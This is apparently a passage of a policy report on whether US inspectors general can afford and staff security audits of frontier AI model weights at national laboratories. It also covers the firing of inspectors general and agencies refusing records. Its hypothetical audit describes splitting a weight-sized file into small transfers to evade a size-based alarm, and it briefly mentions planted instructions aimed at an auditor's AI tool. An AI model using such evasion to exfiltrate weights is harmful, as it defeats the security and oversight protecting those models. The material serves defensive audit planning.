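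A high return is thus a reasonable argument for the offices as a whole, but it is weak evidence of whether they spend enough on security. The money also does not necessarily help the offices do more. The Energy Department's office returned over $17 million to the Treasury in fiscal year 2025 but still depends on Congress for its budget.

### Should the budget follow the agency's spending?

Obernolte's suggestion points to another test, comparing an inspector general's budget with the agency's. In 2023, Donaldson's office had in mind 0.35 per cent of the money in the new laws, or $264.7 million. The same percentage of the Department of Energy's 2026 budget would be about $172 million. That is close to the $165.2 million the office said it needed for its existing work, and almost twice what it received.

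The match may not support the higher figure, because the office may have used a similar ratio to arrive at both. To justify 0.35 per cent, the office would also need to show which audits that share would fund and which ones a smaller share would rule out, and its 2023 report shows neither.

The result depends heavily on what counts as spending. Federal News Network put the department's budget at just over $44 billion in 2022, and at more than $478 billion once it included new grants, lending authority and other funds. An OIG budget of $90 million is 0.2 per cent of the smaller sum and 0.02 per cent of the larger. A dollar of unused lending authority creates less oversight work than a dollar the department pays to a contractor, although loans do need oversight.

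An agency's size is also a poor guide to its need for audits. At the Energy Department's 2026 ratio, the defence inspector general would receive almost $2 billion and the NSF's about $16 million, enough for around 50 people at the energy office's average cost per employee. If Congress accepted the President's request to cut the NSF's budget to $4.0 billion, the same ratio would give its inspector general about $7 million, although the office would still have years of earlier grants to check.

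The link between spending and risk is especially weak for AI. Cleaning up a former weapons plant can cost billions of dollars and involve few secrets that a foreign government wants. A model for designing weapons parts might cost a tiny fraction of that and fit on a portable drive. A budget based on spending would give the inspector general much more money to oversee the cleanup than the model.

The ratio is more useful for tracking one agency over time, which doesn't require knowing what the right ratio is. The President's 2027 requests would increase the Energy Department's budget by about a fifth and cut its inspector general's by 14 per cent, leaving each auditor with more spending to oversee.

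## What would proper security audits of frontier AI research need?

Whether an inspector general's office has enough money depends on what its audits involve. The example here is a hypothetical audit of who can access an AI model's weights at a national laboratory. The numbers are also hypothetical, but the steps are those of an ordinary federal performance audit.

The laboratory has further trained a company's frontier model on unpublished data about reactor materials. The resulting model is six months old and has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

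### Planning and criteria

Auditors begin by turning the subject into a question, which here is whether anyone who has no need to copy the model weights can do so. *Field Work Standards for Performance Audits*, a chapter of the 2007 Yellow Book, describes audit objectives as questions that auditors answer by comparing evidence with criteria. A newer edition, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), governs performance audits that begin on or after December 15, 2025.

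The auditors next have to set the scope, and an inexperienced team would make it too narrow. Many people outside the project may be able to access the model's weights, including storage administrators, the staff who run backups and the supplier's technicians. Automated programs also have accounts, and an AI agent may be using a researcher's password.

The weights also exist in several places. Training software saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and engineers make compressed copies that run faster. At half a byte per weight, a compressed copy of this model takes up 35 gigabytes and may work almost as well as the original. Auditors who ask only about the final file would miss these other versions. Under the Yellow Book, planning continues throughout an audit, so auditors can widen the scope if they learn of another copy.

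No federal rule specifies how well a laboratory must protect weights, so the auditors have to take their criteria from NIST's controls, the laboratory's contract and its own security plan. This laboratory's unusually specific plan allows 12 named people to read the weights, requires managers to review the list every quarter, and gives them one working day to close the account of anyone who leaves. The auditors go through these criteria with the managers before testing anything, because the managers will find it harder to dispute a rule once they have agreed that it applies.

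### Access logs and interviews

The auditors then ask the storage system for every account that has permission to read the weights. They get 61:

- 12 belong to the people named in the plan.
- 31 belong to researchers on an older project that used the same folder.
- 9 belong to administrators.
- 5 belong to automated programs.
- 4 belong to people who have left the laboratory.

The access logs show who opened the files, not just who had permission to. In the past 90 days, 19 accounts opened them, including seven that were not on the approved list. The laboratory deletes its logs after 90 days, so there is no record of who opened the files during the first half of the model's existence.

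The auditors interview researchers to learn what they can't learn from the logs, and ask them to show how they use the model on a normal working day. One researcher says that the queue for the main cluster was too long, so she copied a checkpoint to a test machine in another building. Nobody had told her not to. That machine was missing from the laboratory's list of systems that hold the model, and the auditors would not have found it by reading policies.

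### Technical testing

Auditors need to know whether anyone would notice a theft. Inspectors general have tested this on ordinary government systems. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) examined the bureau that administers export controls. According to FedScoop, the office's testers played an attacker who had already broken in, or a disloyal insider. The bureau "did not effectively detect and respond to our simulated malicious activities", as quoted in FEDweek's *Another Simulated Attack Finds Weakness in Agency Cyber Defenses*. The office made 13 recommendations.

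An even closer precedent is the Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data* (2024), which tested whether outsiders could get at data the department stored in the cloud. According to SC Media's *Department of Interior OIG successfully hacks agency cloud in test*, the testers carried out more than 100 mock breaches between March 2022 and June 2023 while monitoring the department's logs. They got past the department's defences with well-known techniques and a publicly available tool.

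In the hypothetical audit, the testers create a 140-gigabyte file of random numbers and give it the same permissions as the weights. They log in as a researcher from the older project, split the file into 35 pieces of 4 gigabytes and send them to a computer outside the laboratory. At one gigabit per second, the transfer takes about 19 minutes. The laboratory's alarm goes off only for single transfers of more than 50 gigabytes, and five days later nobody has responded.

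The testers use a dummy file because an audit can itself expose a model to theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists the risks to developers of letting in outside evaluators, such as stolen passwords and access that remains open after the work ends. The paper, which Google supported, deals with private evaluators rather than government auditors, but the risks are much the same for both. Auditors who can answer their question without touching the real weights should do so.

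### The finding

The auditors send the laboratory and the department a draft, consider their comments and remove details that would help a thief. Their main finding, in its four standard parts, might read:

- **Criteria:** The laboratory's security plan allows 12 named people to read the model's weights. Managers must review the list every quarter and close a departing employee's account within one working day.
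- **Condition:** 61 accounts could read the weights, including four that belonged to former employees. Testers copied a dummy file of the same size out of the laboratory, and nobody responded within five days.
- **Cause:** Staff stored the weights in a folder that kept the permissions of an older project. The laboratory had not given anyone the job of reviewing the list, and its alarm did not add up small transfers.
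- **Effect:** Anyone who controlled one of the 49 extra accounts could have taken the model. The auditors found no sign of theft, but they cannot rule it out because the logs cover only 90 days.

The recommendations should mainly address the cause. If the auditors only asked the laboratory to delete the 49 accounts, the list would soon grow again. They should instead recommend a separate folder for the weights, a named person to review access, an alarm that counts total transfers, and logs that go back at least a year.

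### What the audit required

An auditor with no technical training could have compared the list of accounts with the list of approved people. The rest of the audit needed security engineers who understand machine learning. They had to know that a checkpoint is worth stealing, that a thief can compress and split the weights, and that a program that runs the model needs access to the weights. They also had to judge whether a researcher who claims to need the weights could do the same work just as well by sending questions to the model.

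In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) discusses a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. She doubts that inspectors general or GAO have the deep technical expertise to test how such a project manages its risks, and notes that few people know both AI and auditing. The project would be much harder to audit than one laboratory's model of reactor materials. To audit that model, an office could pair an experienced auditor with an engineer instead of finding one person with both skills.

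The engineer's tests must then meet audit standards. GAO found that the Department of Energy OIG's audit manual had no process for documenting specialists' work, a gap the office closed in August 2024. This documentation matters because a laboratory that disputes a finding will want to see exactly what the testers did.

If the laboratory had trained its model on secret weapons data, everyone on the team would have needed a security clearance and a secure place to work. Even in an unclassified audit, the working papers list 49 accounts through which someone could steal the model. The team could borrow a room and computers from the laboratory, but its staff might then be able to see what the auditors were looking at.

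Outside contractors can supply skills that an office needs for only a few weeks a year. In 2022, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services worked with BreakPoint Labs to test the department's cloud systems, using penetration tests and simulated phishing emails, according to SC Media. Contractors need the same clearances as employees. The office would also have to avoid any firm that sells security services to the laboratory, since that firm might be testing its own work.

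Finally, auditors need to check each laboratory more than once. The energy office's recent reviews of research security took about a year and a half, long enough for a laboratory to replace its model and change most of the accounts. It would be better to do one thorough audit and then repeat the checks that take the fewest resources, such as the comparison of accounts, every few months.

### How scarce are the specialists?

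The best evidence on the government's AI security expertise comes from *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study by LawAI, a think tank that works on law and AI. It examines whether the government could bring in experts quickly during a crisis. Audits are slower and more predictable than crises, but they require many of the same experts.

The study finds that most of these experts work outside government. Frontier AI companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, while the government's testing centre, CAISI, had just over 20 staff when LawAI wrote. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 AI specialists in 2024, and some have since resigned. An audit of model weights needs people who know both AI and cybersecurity, and officials told LawAI that such people were particularly hard to find.

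One person interviewed for the study thought the shortage was less severe at the national laboratories. That would help keep the research secure but would be of little help to the inspector general, who would be auditing those laboratories. An engineer from one laboratory could help examine another, but both get most of their money from the same department.

Pay is one obstacle to hiring security specialists. LawAI argues that the government could not afford to keep hundreds of them at private-sector salaries, and that pay ceilings would probably prevent it from offering those salaries anyway. An inspector general would need only a handful of specialists, so the total cost is less of an obstacle, but the ceilings would still limit what each one could earn. The energy office put the cost of an experienced auditor at $80 an hour in 2024, according to GAO, or about $166,000 over a full year.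 A security engineer who can earn several times that at an AI company would need a reason other than pay to take the job.

Hiring is also slow, and even the faster federal methods routinely take three to six months. A Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material can take six months to more than a year. If one process follows the other, a new engineer may wait nine to 18 months before seeing a classified log. Only US citizens can get these clearances, and most people in the United States with doctorates in AI were born abroad, though some have since become citizens.

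Temporary appointments avoid some of these problems but create others. Federal agencies can appoint experts and consultants from private companies, but LawAI notes that these people are not allowed to do work that regular employees already do. That restriction might not matter much to an office that has no AI engineers. Conflicts of interest would matter more, because many AI specialists own shares or options in their employers. An engineer with a stake in OpenAI could hardly audit how a laboratory protects an OpenAI model.

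### A warning about cost estimates

GAO's *Inspector General's Budget Estimates for Audits of Certain Contractors' Costs Need Improvement* (July 2025) describes how the Energy Department's inspector general badly underestimated the cost of a new kind of technical audit it had recently set up.

The contractors that run the department's laboratories and plants can draw money directly from federal accounts without sending an invoice, so auditors have to check afterwards whether the costs were allowable. The OIG once did these checks itself but struggled to finish on time because it lacked resources. From the early 1990s it let the contractors' own internal auditors do the work and carried out a limited review of the results. Its later reviews found that these internal audits did not examine the costs adequately.

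In 2021 the office decided to bring in independent auditors. It estimated that this would take 87 full-time equivalents and $18.7 million a year. By its budget request for fiscal year 2025, the estimate had risen to $43.7 million a year, more than twice as much. GAO found three flaws in the original figure:

- It assumed that the office's own employees would do the audits. The office did not have enough of them, so it also used a private accounting firm and auditors from the Departments of Defense and the Interior, whose costs differ. In 2024 the private firm charged between $110 and $185 an hour.
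- It covered only the audits of costs. The office later decided that it also needed related work, such as reviews of contractors' business systems.
- It assumed that the department would always have 23 of these contracts. By the time of GAO's report there were 25.

The number of contracts was probably the least important of these. At the average cost in the 2021 estimate, two more contracts would add about $1.6 million, a small part of the $25 million increase. The office had mainly misjudged who would do the work and how much work there was.

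Officials told GAO that they had never meant the 2021 figure to be precise. They had little data of their own, relied on figures from the Pentagon's contract auditors, and wanted to start a discussion and win support. GAO accepts that a rough estimate can help managers compare broad options, but says nobody should use one to set a budget. An office needs a life-cycle estimate for that, which counts every cost from first planning to the end of the programme and compares the alternatives. Without one, Congress may fund a programme at half its real cost, and the office must then do fewer audits or take staff from other work. The inspector general agreed to prepare such estimates.

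The $43.7 million would be 51 per cent of the office's budget for fiscal year 2025, 49 per cent of its 2026 budget and 56 per cent of the 2027 request. The office probably spends much less on cost audits. It had the equivalent of 40 full-time staff working on them in March 2024, which would cost about $7 million at its 2025 average for pay and benefits. Even if almost all of its 2025 money for outside support also went to these audits, the total would be about $16 million, not counting overheads.

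By December 2024 the office's new division had not completed any audits, while the office's outside partners had completed 14. An AI security team could easily be just as slow to produce its first report. Without such a team, an office might be tempted to rely on the laboratories' own security tests, much as it once relied on the contractors' auditors.

### What might an AI security team cost?

The following illustrative calculation is a rough estimate of the kind GAO warns against, so it can help compare teams of different sizes but could not support a budget request. The first two assumptions come from the Department of Energy's budget tables for its inspector general, and the others are guesses.

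- **Pay and benefits, from the budget tables:** $220,000 per person per year. This is the $52.0 million requested for 2027 divided by 237 full-time equivalents.
- **Computers and shared services, from the budget tables:** $62,000 per person. This is the office's other requested expenses, without training, divided by the same number.
- **Travel and training, assumed:** $15,000 and $10,000 per person, about three and four times the office's planned averages.
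- **Outside specialists, assumed:** 1,000 hours per audit at $300 an hour, well above what the accounting firm charged.
- **Secure rooms and test computers, assumed:** between $100,000 and $1.5 million a year. The smallest team would mostly borrow them.
- **Working time, assumed:** 1,600 hours of audit work per person per year, and 4,800 hours for each laboratory, including a return visit.

| | Small team | Medium team | Large team |
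|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (FTE) | 4 | 10 | 25 |
| Staff, travel, training and shared services | $1.2 million | $3.1 million | $7.7 million |
| Outside specialists | $0.3 million | $0.9 million | $2.4 million |
| Secure rooms and test computers | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Total per year | $1.6 million | $4.5 million | $11.6 million |
| Share of the office's 2027 request | 2% | 6% | 15% |
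| Laboratories audited per year | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Time to cover all 17 national laboratories | 17 years | About 6 years | About 2 years |

The small team is affordable but could do little more than show that such audits are possible. It would also be fragile, because its only machine learning engineer might leave for a better-paid job. The medium team could visit the laboratories with the most sensitive models every two or three years and leave the others for later. Only the large team could keep up with the whole system, and it would cost almost as much as the $12.6 million that the President proposed to cut from the office's budget. None of the three teams would have time for the universities and companies that lead most of the first Genesis projects.

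The result depends heavily on these guesses. If the medium team were made up entirely of engineers who cost 50% more than the office's average employee, it would cost $1.1 million more. If each audit took twice as long, the team would cover half as many laboratories. If the estimate were too low by the same factor as the one from 2021, the medium team would cost more than $10 million a year.

AVERI, a new private institute for independent AI audits, offers a loose comparison. It wants to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Spread over three years, that would be about $310,000 per person per year, close to the $307,000 assumed here before adding the cost of outside specialists and secure rooms. Over two years, it would be about $464,000.

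### Could AI tools reduce the need?

AI tools could save time on the most repetitive parts of the audit. A model could match thousands of accounts with staff records, search contracts for security terms and pick out unusual transfers for an auditor to check. The energy office already plans to use AI in its data analysis.

AI agents might also do some of the work of human testers. Agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which shows that they can attack real systems but is also a good reason not to run one on a laboratory's live network without strict limits. An auditor's AI tool would need access to sensitive logs, so an attacker who planted instructions for it to follow could do serious damage. For classified work, the tool would have to run on an approved secure system.

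If AI tools cut the staff time for each audit by a quarter, the medium team could examine four laboratories a year instead of three. But the team would still need clearances, secure rooms and site visits. It would also need people who can tell when the tools are wrong, because a laboratory could discredit the whole report by finding a few false accusations in it.

### Help from AI companies

Companies could donate some of the expertise that inspectors general lack. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI promised $5 million in training, technical support and product credits over the following year to bodies that oversee national security in democracies. The company also plans to test tools that help reviewers reconstruct how AI contributed to a government decision, including what information the AI received and which other software it used.

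The programme covers how governments use AI, not how well anyone protects the models. An auditor who learned to trace an AI-assisted decision would still not know how to test the storage that holds a model's weights. Some of the training might carry over, since both tasks involve reading the logs of AI systems. The whole sum would also pay for the medium team for only about a year, and inspectors general would presumably have to share it with other oversight bodies.

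A developer that trains the people who oversee its customers has an obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI wants more government work. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI's head of federal partnerships said in June 2025 that she was working on four projects, involving the national laboratories, the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and the defence industry. OpenAI is also a Genesis Mission partner, so an inspector general could end up using OpenAI's training and tools to judge whether a laboratory protects an OpenAI model.

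Even trainers acting in good faith would naturally teach auditors to use the records that OpenAI's products keep, and might spend less time on what those records leave out. Auditors who depend on a company for free software may also hesitate to criticise the company, especially if their office cannot afford to replace the software when the credits run out.

OpenAI has anticipated some of these objections and says that it does not and should not oversee the government. The participating bodies will keep control of their evidence and findings, and the tools will work with other companies' models where feasible. These terms would help keep an audit confidential, but they would not stop an office from becoming dependent on the company.

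Refusing all help from AI companies would also have a drawback, because they know their own models better than anyone else does. An inspector general could accept general training from several developers and from universities, and publish a list of what the office received. For an audit involving one company's model, the office could pay for its own tools and choose a lead engineer whom that company had not trained.

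## Does weak independence or access limit oversight more than money does?

An inspector general's office with enough money and good engineers could still fail to audit AI research if the President dismissed its head over an unwelcome finding or the agency refused to hand over records. Since January 2025 the President has dismissed many inspectors general, and several agencies have refused to give their auditors records, but no known case involved an audit of AI research.

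### The removals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, the White House personnel office sent 17 inspectors general the same two-sentence email, firing them immediately "due to changing priorities". Agency heads then cut off the fired inspectors general from their devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

The President had not given Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked him for both but had received no answer by September, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*.

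Pasternak, writing for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted at least 21 removals of inspectors general by March 2026. Barack Obama and Joe Biden each removed one. The timing of several later removals suggests retaliation. Trump dismissed the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development a day after the office warned that staff cuts had weakened controls on $8.2 billion of aid. He replaced the acting inspector general at the Department of Education less than two weeks after she told Congress in a letter that the department was withholding documents. The inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency lost his job while preparing a similar letter.

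The timing does not prove motive, and it cannot explain why the President dismissed 17 people at once in January. Pasternak quotes his explanation that they were "not my people". An inspector general who audited the Genesis Mission, one of the President's priorities, would have reason to remember these cases. But there is no public evidence that anyone has avoided such an audit, so the effect on AI research is an inference.

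### What the courts have decided

Eight of the dismissed officials sued in February 2025, including the inspectors general of the Departments of Defense, Veterans Affairs, and Health and Human Services. They asked for reinstatement and back pay.

In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that President Trump had violated the Inspector General Act. She still refused to reinstate the inspectors general he had removed, because he could give proper notice and remove them again 30 days later. In her view, losing those 30 days was not the irreparable harm required for an order reinstating them. She postponed a decision on back pay and other remedies until the Supreme Court had ruled in a related case.

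That case was the US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which concerned a law that let the President remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On June 29, 2026, the Court struck down this protection by six votes to three and overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

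Inspectors general have much weaker protection than the commissioners had. The President can remove them for any reason as long as he explains why and waits, so the ruling does not clearly settle whether the notice requirement is valid. But the ruling makes it harder for Congress to give inspectors general stronger protection. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices have no executive power, but his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

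Lower courts have since limited the ruling's reach. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes the first decision on "inferior officers", officials who work under a more senior appointee, in which the judge upheld their protection from removal. Another judge, Jesse Furman, ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully dismissed the federal prosecutor Maurene Comey (CBS News, *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*). He found that *Slaughter* did not apply to inferior officers, and the department plans to appeal (The Pulse of NH, *Judge rules Trump DOJ 'unlawfully' fired Maurene Comey*).

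Inspectors general also work under a superior, the agency head. But the President fills the posts of those he dismissed in January, while the Attorney General can legally remove a prosecutor like Comey. The rulings are therefore only a loose guide to how a court would treat an inspector general.

In July 2026, Reyes told both sides in the inspectors general's case to prepare for a conference in late August on how to resolve it. No later ruling is known.

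### The case for presidential control

The administration argued in court that the law does not require the President to wait 30 days after notifying Congress before removing an inspector general, according to Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al*. Soskin (2025), a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, supported the administration in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*. He argued that under the Constitution the President may normally remove executive officials at will, and that the few exceptions do not cover inspectors general. America First Legal, a conservative group that helped with the brief, added that reinstating the plaintiffs would make executive officials less accountable.

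This argument has some force. Inspectors general can issue subpoenas, and some of their investigators can make arrests. Voters do not elect inspectors general, so they could hold only the President responsible if one abused these powers, and he could hardly answer for abuse he had no power to stop.

The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith (2025) thought the removals were probably lawful because the notice requirement was probably unconstitutional. But he thought Congress could limit whom the President chooses as an acting replacement, and that these limits were the more important part of the 2022 law. According to House Oversight Committee Democrats, the President replaced the Department of Education's acting inspector general with a senior agent from the Federal Reserve Board's inspector general's office, which fits Goldsmith's view. The limits on acting officials do not stop the President from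 nominating a political ally to the permanent post, although the Senate can reject the nominee.

### Who has led the offices since

More than three-quarters of the presidentially appointed inspector general posts were vacant in October 2025, according to Pasternak. The table covers the offices with the clearest links to federally funded AI research. It includes Health and Human Services because that department's inspector general also oversees the National Institutes of Health (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Trump fires HHS Inspector General*).

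| Office | Link to AI research | Leadership after January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Genesis Mission, national laboratories | An official performing the inspector general's duties in December 2025 |
| Defense | Military AI and weapons design | Platte Moring, nominated by July 2025 and in office by June 2026 |
| Health and Human Services | Medical research | Thomas March Bell, in office by March 2026 |
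| Veterans Affairs | Health records for a Genesis project | Cheryl Mason, since August 2025 |
| Intelligence Community | Classified AI, shared security practices | Christopher Fox, confirmed in October 2025 |

The vacancy at the Department of Energy is the most relevant to the Genesis Mission. By late July 2025 the President had nominated nine inspectors general, none for Energy, and it is unclear who has led the office since December. The office still published critical findings in 2026 about cybersecurity and the vetting of foreign ties, but staff had begun some of that work by early 2025. Whether the office opens an audit of the Genesis Mission would be a better test of its independence.

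A permanent appointment does not guarantee independence either. Pasternak cites a Government Executive count showing that six of the eight inspectors general Trump had appointed since January 2025 had held political or policy posts in one of his administrations. At his confirmation hearing, Bell said he would "support the initiatives" of the President and the health secretary. Fox was a senior adviser to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, before he became the inspector general responsible for reviewing her office.

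Fox's post matters for AI security because the June 2026 memorandum makes the Director one of three officials responsible for the baseline security practices. Before Fox arrived, Gabbard's office had placed an adviser who reported to her inside the inspector general's office and had put the acting general counsel there on leave. CIGIE told the House committee in May 2025 that the adviser's appointment created "significant independence issues". None of this shows that anyone changed a finding, and Fox, as a former adviser, may know better than an outsider where to look. But a member of Congress could reasonably ask him to step aside from any review of decisions he helped make.

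### Refused records

Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has given the most detailed account of refused records. His letter to Congress of March 2, 2026, which Peters (2026) attached to his own letter, lists 11 cases in which the department denied Cuffari's office access. Trump appointed Cuffari during his first term as president, so Cuffari is not an obvious opponent of the administration.

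In one dispute, Cuffari's investigators asked in April 2025 for access to a counterintelligence database they needed for a criminal case with national security implications. The department wanted conditions that would have revealed details of the case to people who might be connected to its subjects. In July it promised access if the Director of National Intelligence agreed. The office obtained that agreement in September but still could not use the database.

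In other cases, two intelligence agencies outside the department had approved access to compartmented programmes, whose secrets are restricted to people with special approval. The department's own intelligence office then refused to give Cuffari and his staff the formal briefing they needed to see the material. Cuffari's office had begun reviewing how the Secret Service handled intelligence about threats after the attempted assassination of Trump in July 2024, and the refusal delayed that review.

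The department's general counsel, James Percival, replied to Cuffari in January 2026. Cuffari quotes him as asking the office to justify its requests according to "six distinct variables". Percival also suggested that the office wanted unlimited access to every information system and might go on "fishing expeditions". Cuffari denied both claims and said his office tells the department the subject, scope and objective of every audit at the start.

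Percival's concern has some basis, because every extra person with standing access to a counterintelligence database could leak from it, and an auditor's stolen account would be useful to a spy. But Congress gave inspectors general a broad right to records with only two exceptions, and Cuffari says Percival's letter relied on neither.

Agencies can also undermine an audit by supplying only part of the data. The Transportation Security Administration gave Cuffari's auditors extracts from a passenger-screening database, and the auditors could not check whether the extracts were accurate. Similarly, managers at a laboratory that trains AI models could choose which access records to send and leave out the accounts of former employees. Auditors without direct access to the storage system might never know.

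The Department of Education went further in 2025. It cancelled interviews that auditors had arranged with its staff and insisted that its lawyers attend any new ones. A researcher who had copied model weights to an unapproved machine would probably be less willing to admit it with the agency's lawyer present. The department told members of Congress that it looked forward to "collaborative engagement", but by July it had not supplied all the documents.

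None of these disputes involved the Department of Energy or AI research. They show that a determined agency can delay an inspector general for months, but not how often such delays happen.

### When an agency head can stop an audit

The Secretary of Homeland Security can restrict or end an audit that involves intelligence, counterintelligence or similar national security matters. Under section 417 of the U.S. Code chapter on inspectors general, the Secretary must conclude that this is necessary to prevent the disclosure of sensitive information, preserve national security or avoid significant harm to the country's interests, and must then give the inspector general written reasons. The inspector general must tell the President and Congress, and say whether he or she agrees with the decision.

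The Secretary of Defense has a comparable power under another section of the same chapter, and the Director of National Intelligence has one under a separate law. The Secretary of Energy appears to have no such power.

These powers could apply to classified AI research. Suppose the Department of Defense pays for a model that designs missile parts, and the department's inspector general wants to test who can copy the weights. The Secretary might stop the audit because it would reveal the missile's design to more people. That could be a sound reason if the auditors had poor security. But stopping the audit could also hide that the department had left the weights on an open server, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

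If an Energy Department laboratory held the model, the department's inspector general could still examine how the laboratory protected it. But the inspector general would need permission to see the defence secrets involved, and the Pentagon could refuse.

When an audit is stopped by formal order, Congress at least finds out. Cuffari had never received such an order when he wrote, although DHS had been blocking some of his requests for almost a year. Congress learned the details because he chose to write. He also reported that the Secretary had asked for a list of all his office's open work, including criminal investigations, to consider whether to end any of it.

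### Complaints about the inspectors general themselves

Inspectors general can also use their independence to avoid scrutiny. CIGIE's Integrity Committee handles allegations of misconduct against them and their senior staff. By law it should complete an investigation within 150 days, but GAO found that the shortest had taken 427 days and the longest three years. GAO also found that the committee risked discarding valid complaints in its reviews, and that its final reports sometimes differed from the investigators' conclusions.

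House Republicans responded by threatening to take the job away from CIGIE, according to *Who's Watching the Watchdogs* (Lucas, 2026) in the conservative Daily Signal. They had asked for GAO's review after allegations that the committee was investigating Cuffari selectively because he had criticised the Biden administration's border policies. GAO's findings support the complaints about delay and poor procedure, but Lucas's account of them does not establish political bias.

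Mason, who chairs CIGIE and leads the Veterans Affairs office, accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations in principle. She explained that the committee has to borrow investigators from member offices, which have their own work and limited resources. This failure to hold inspectors general accountable may therefore come partly from a lack of staff.

The administration has also used money to put pressure on CIGIE. In September 2025 it withheld funds that Congress had approved, and CIGIE had to furlough 25 employees. The shortage temporarily shut down oversight.gov and threatened the websites of 28 inspector general offices, which whistleblowers use to report wrongdoing anonymously. Without these sites, an engineer might have to find another way to report that a laboratory had left model weights unprotected. The administration later released some of the funds after protests from Congress and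 the public.

Senator Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, was among those who objected to CIGIE's loss of funds. He has also accused the defence inspector general's office of withholding records from Congress in a dispute over its earlier investigation of JEDI, a $10 billion cloud computing contract. Grassley (2026) wrote to Moring on June 11 that the office had cut corners in the investigation and misrepresented the evidence.

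Grassley says the office told him that his committee has no jurisdiction over the Department of Defense and offered him redacted records that were already public. It cited the Senate's rules and a 2017 Justice Department opinion about who in Congress may conduct oversight. Grassley answered that his committee is responsible for criminal law and government information, and that the department had given him similar records in 2019. The office may have good reasons to protect witnesses and investigative files, but an argument about jurisdiction does not explain why these particular records need protection.

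The defence inspector general's office could answer questions about AI research the same way it did in the JEDI dispute. Many committees work on AI security. If the office gave records only to the committees that oversee the department, a senator on another committee who was investigating the theft of a model might have to rely on colleagues to request them.

### Which problem is more serious?

At the Department of Energy, there is stronger evidence that the inspector general's office lacks resources than that the department interferes with its work. According to the inspector general, a lack of resources was already limiting reviews of national security systems in 2023. The office has since lost many of its staff. There is no comparable public complaint that the department refused to give it records. The inspector general's post is vacant, which makes interference more likely, but an additional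 team of security engineers could probably start useful work at the laboratories now.

For classified military research, however, guaranteed access would probably help oversight more than a few additional staff would. The defence inspector general's office had 1,616 employees in 2026, by Pasternak's count, about six times as many as the energy office planned for. It may still need more AI specialists, but they could do little to oversee a project that the Secretary had closed to them.

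Poor access also makes audits more expensive, because staff have to argue over each request. Sometimes the evidence disappears while they wait. The laboratory in the hypothetical audit keeps its access logs for 90 days. If its managers took four months to release the logs and did not save copies, every entry that existed when the auditors asked would have been deleted.

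## Would another way of organising or funding oversight work better?

Congress could reserve money for AI audits, have several inspectors general share specialists, or create an office for the subject. It could also give GAO or outside engineers more of the work. None of these changes would supply the missing rule on how agencies must protect model weights. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They worked less well when they lacked a capable body in charge, clear requirements, checks on compliance or a means of enforcement. Inspectors general can check compliance, but someone else has to write and enforce the requirements.

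### Reserving money for oversight

When Congress funds an AI programme, it could set aside part of the money for the agency's inspector general. The office could then hire people as the programme starts, without taking auditors off other work.

Congress has been uneven in funding inspectors general to oversee new spending. The energy inspector general's office received small amounts from the infrastructure law and the Inflation Reduction Act, and nothing to oversee a $1 billion solar programme in Puerto Rico, according to Federal News Network. The infrastructure law gave the EPA $60 billion, mostly for familiar programmes, and included money for its inspector general. The Inflation Reduction Act then gave the EPA more than $40 billion for new programmes and new recipients, with no money for oversight. Sean O'Donnell, the EPA's inspector general, considered this the biggest risk he faced.

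A small share of AI spending could pay for useful audits. One per cent of the $467.8 million cap on Genesis work in the Senate's 2027 draft would be $4.7 million, slightly more than the estimated annual cost of a ten-person audit team. The 0.35 per cent that the energy inspector general's office had in mind in 2023 would provide $1.6 million, about enough for a team of four.

Start-up money runs out, but a trained model may still be worth stealing years after the grant that paid for it ends. The special inspector general for pandemic recovery (SIGPR) received $25 million in March 2020 and later had to ask for more. The President's 2024 budget proposed $16 million, although the office said it needed $25 million.

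Congress can avoid some of this by providing money that does not expire. The special inspector general for the 2008 bank rescue, the Troubled Asset Relief Program, had such an account. For fiscal year 2023, the office requested only $9 million in new money and planned to draw another $7.5 million from the account, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. Congress should also set a minimum amount, because a percentage would provide very little for overseeing a cheap project, even one that produces a dangerous model.

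### A shared team of specialists

Several inspectors general could share one group of security engineers. The group might spend the spring at an energy laboratory and the autumn at a defence contractor, with each agency's inspector general in charge of the audit there. This would suit the National Science Foundation's inspector general, who may need an expert in machine learning for only a few weeks a year.

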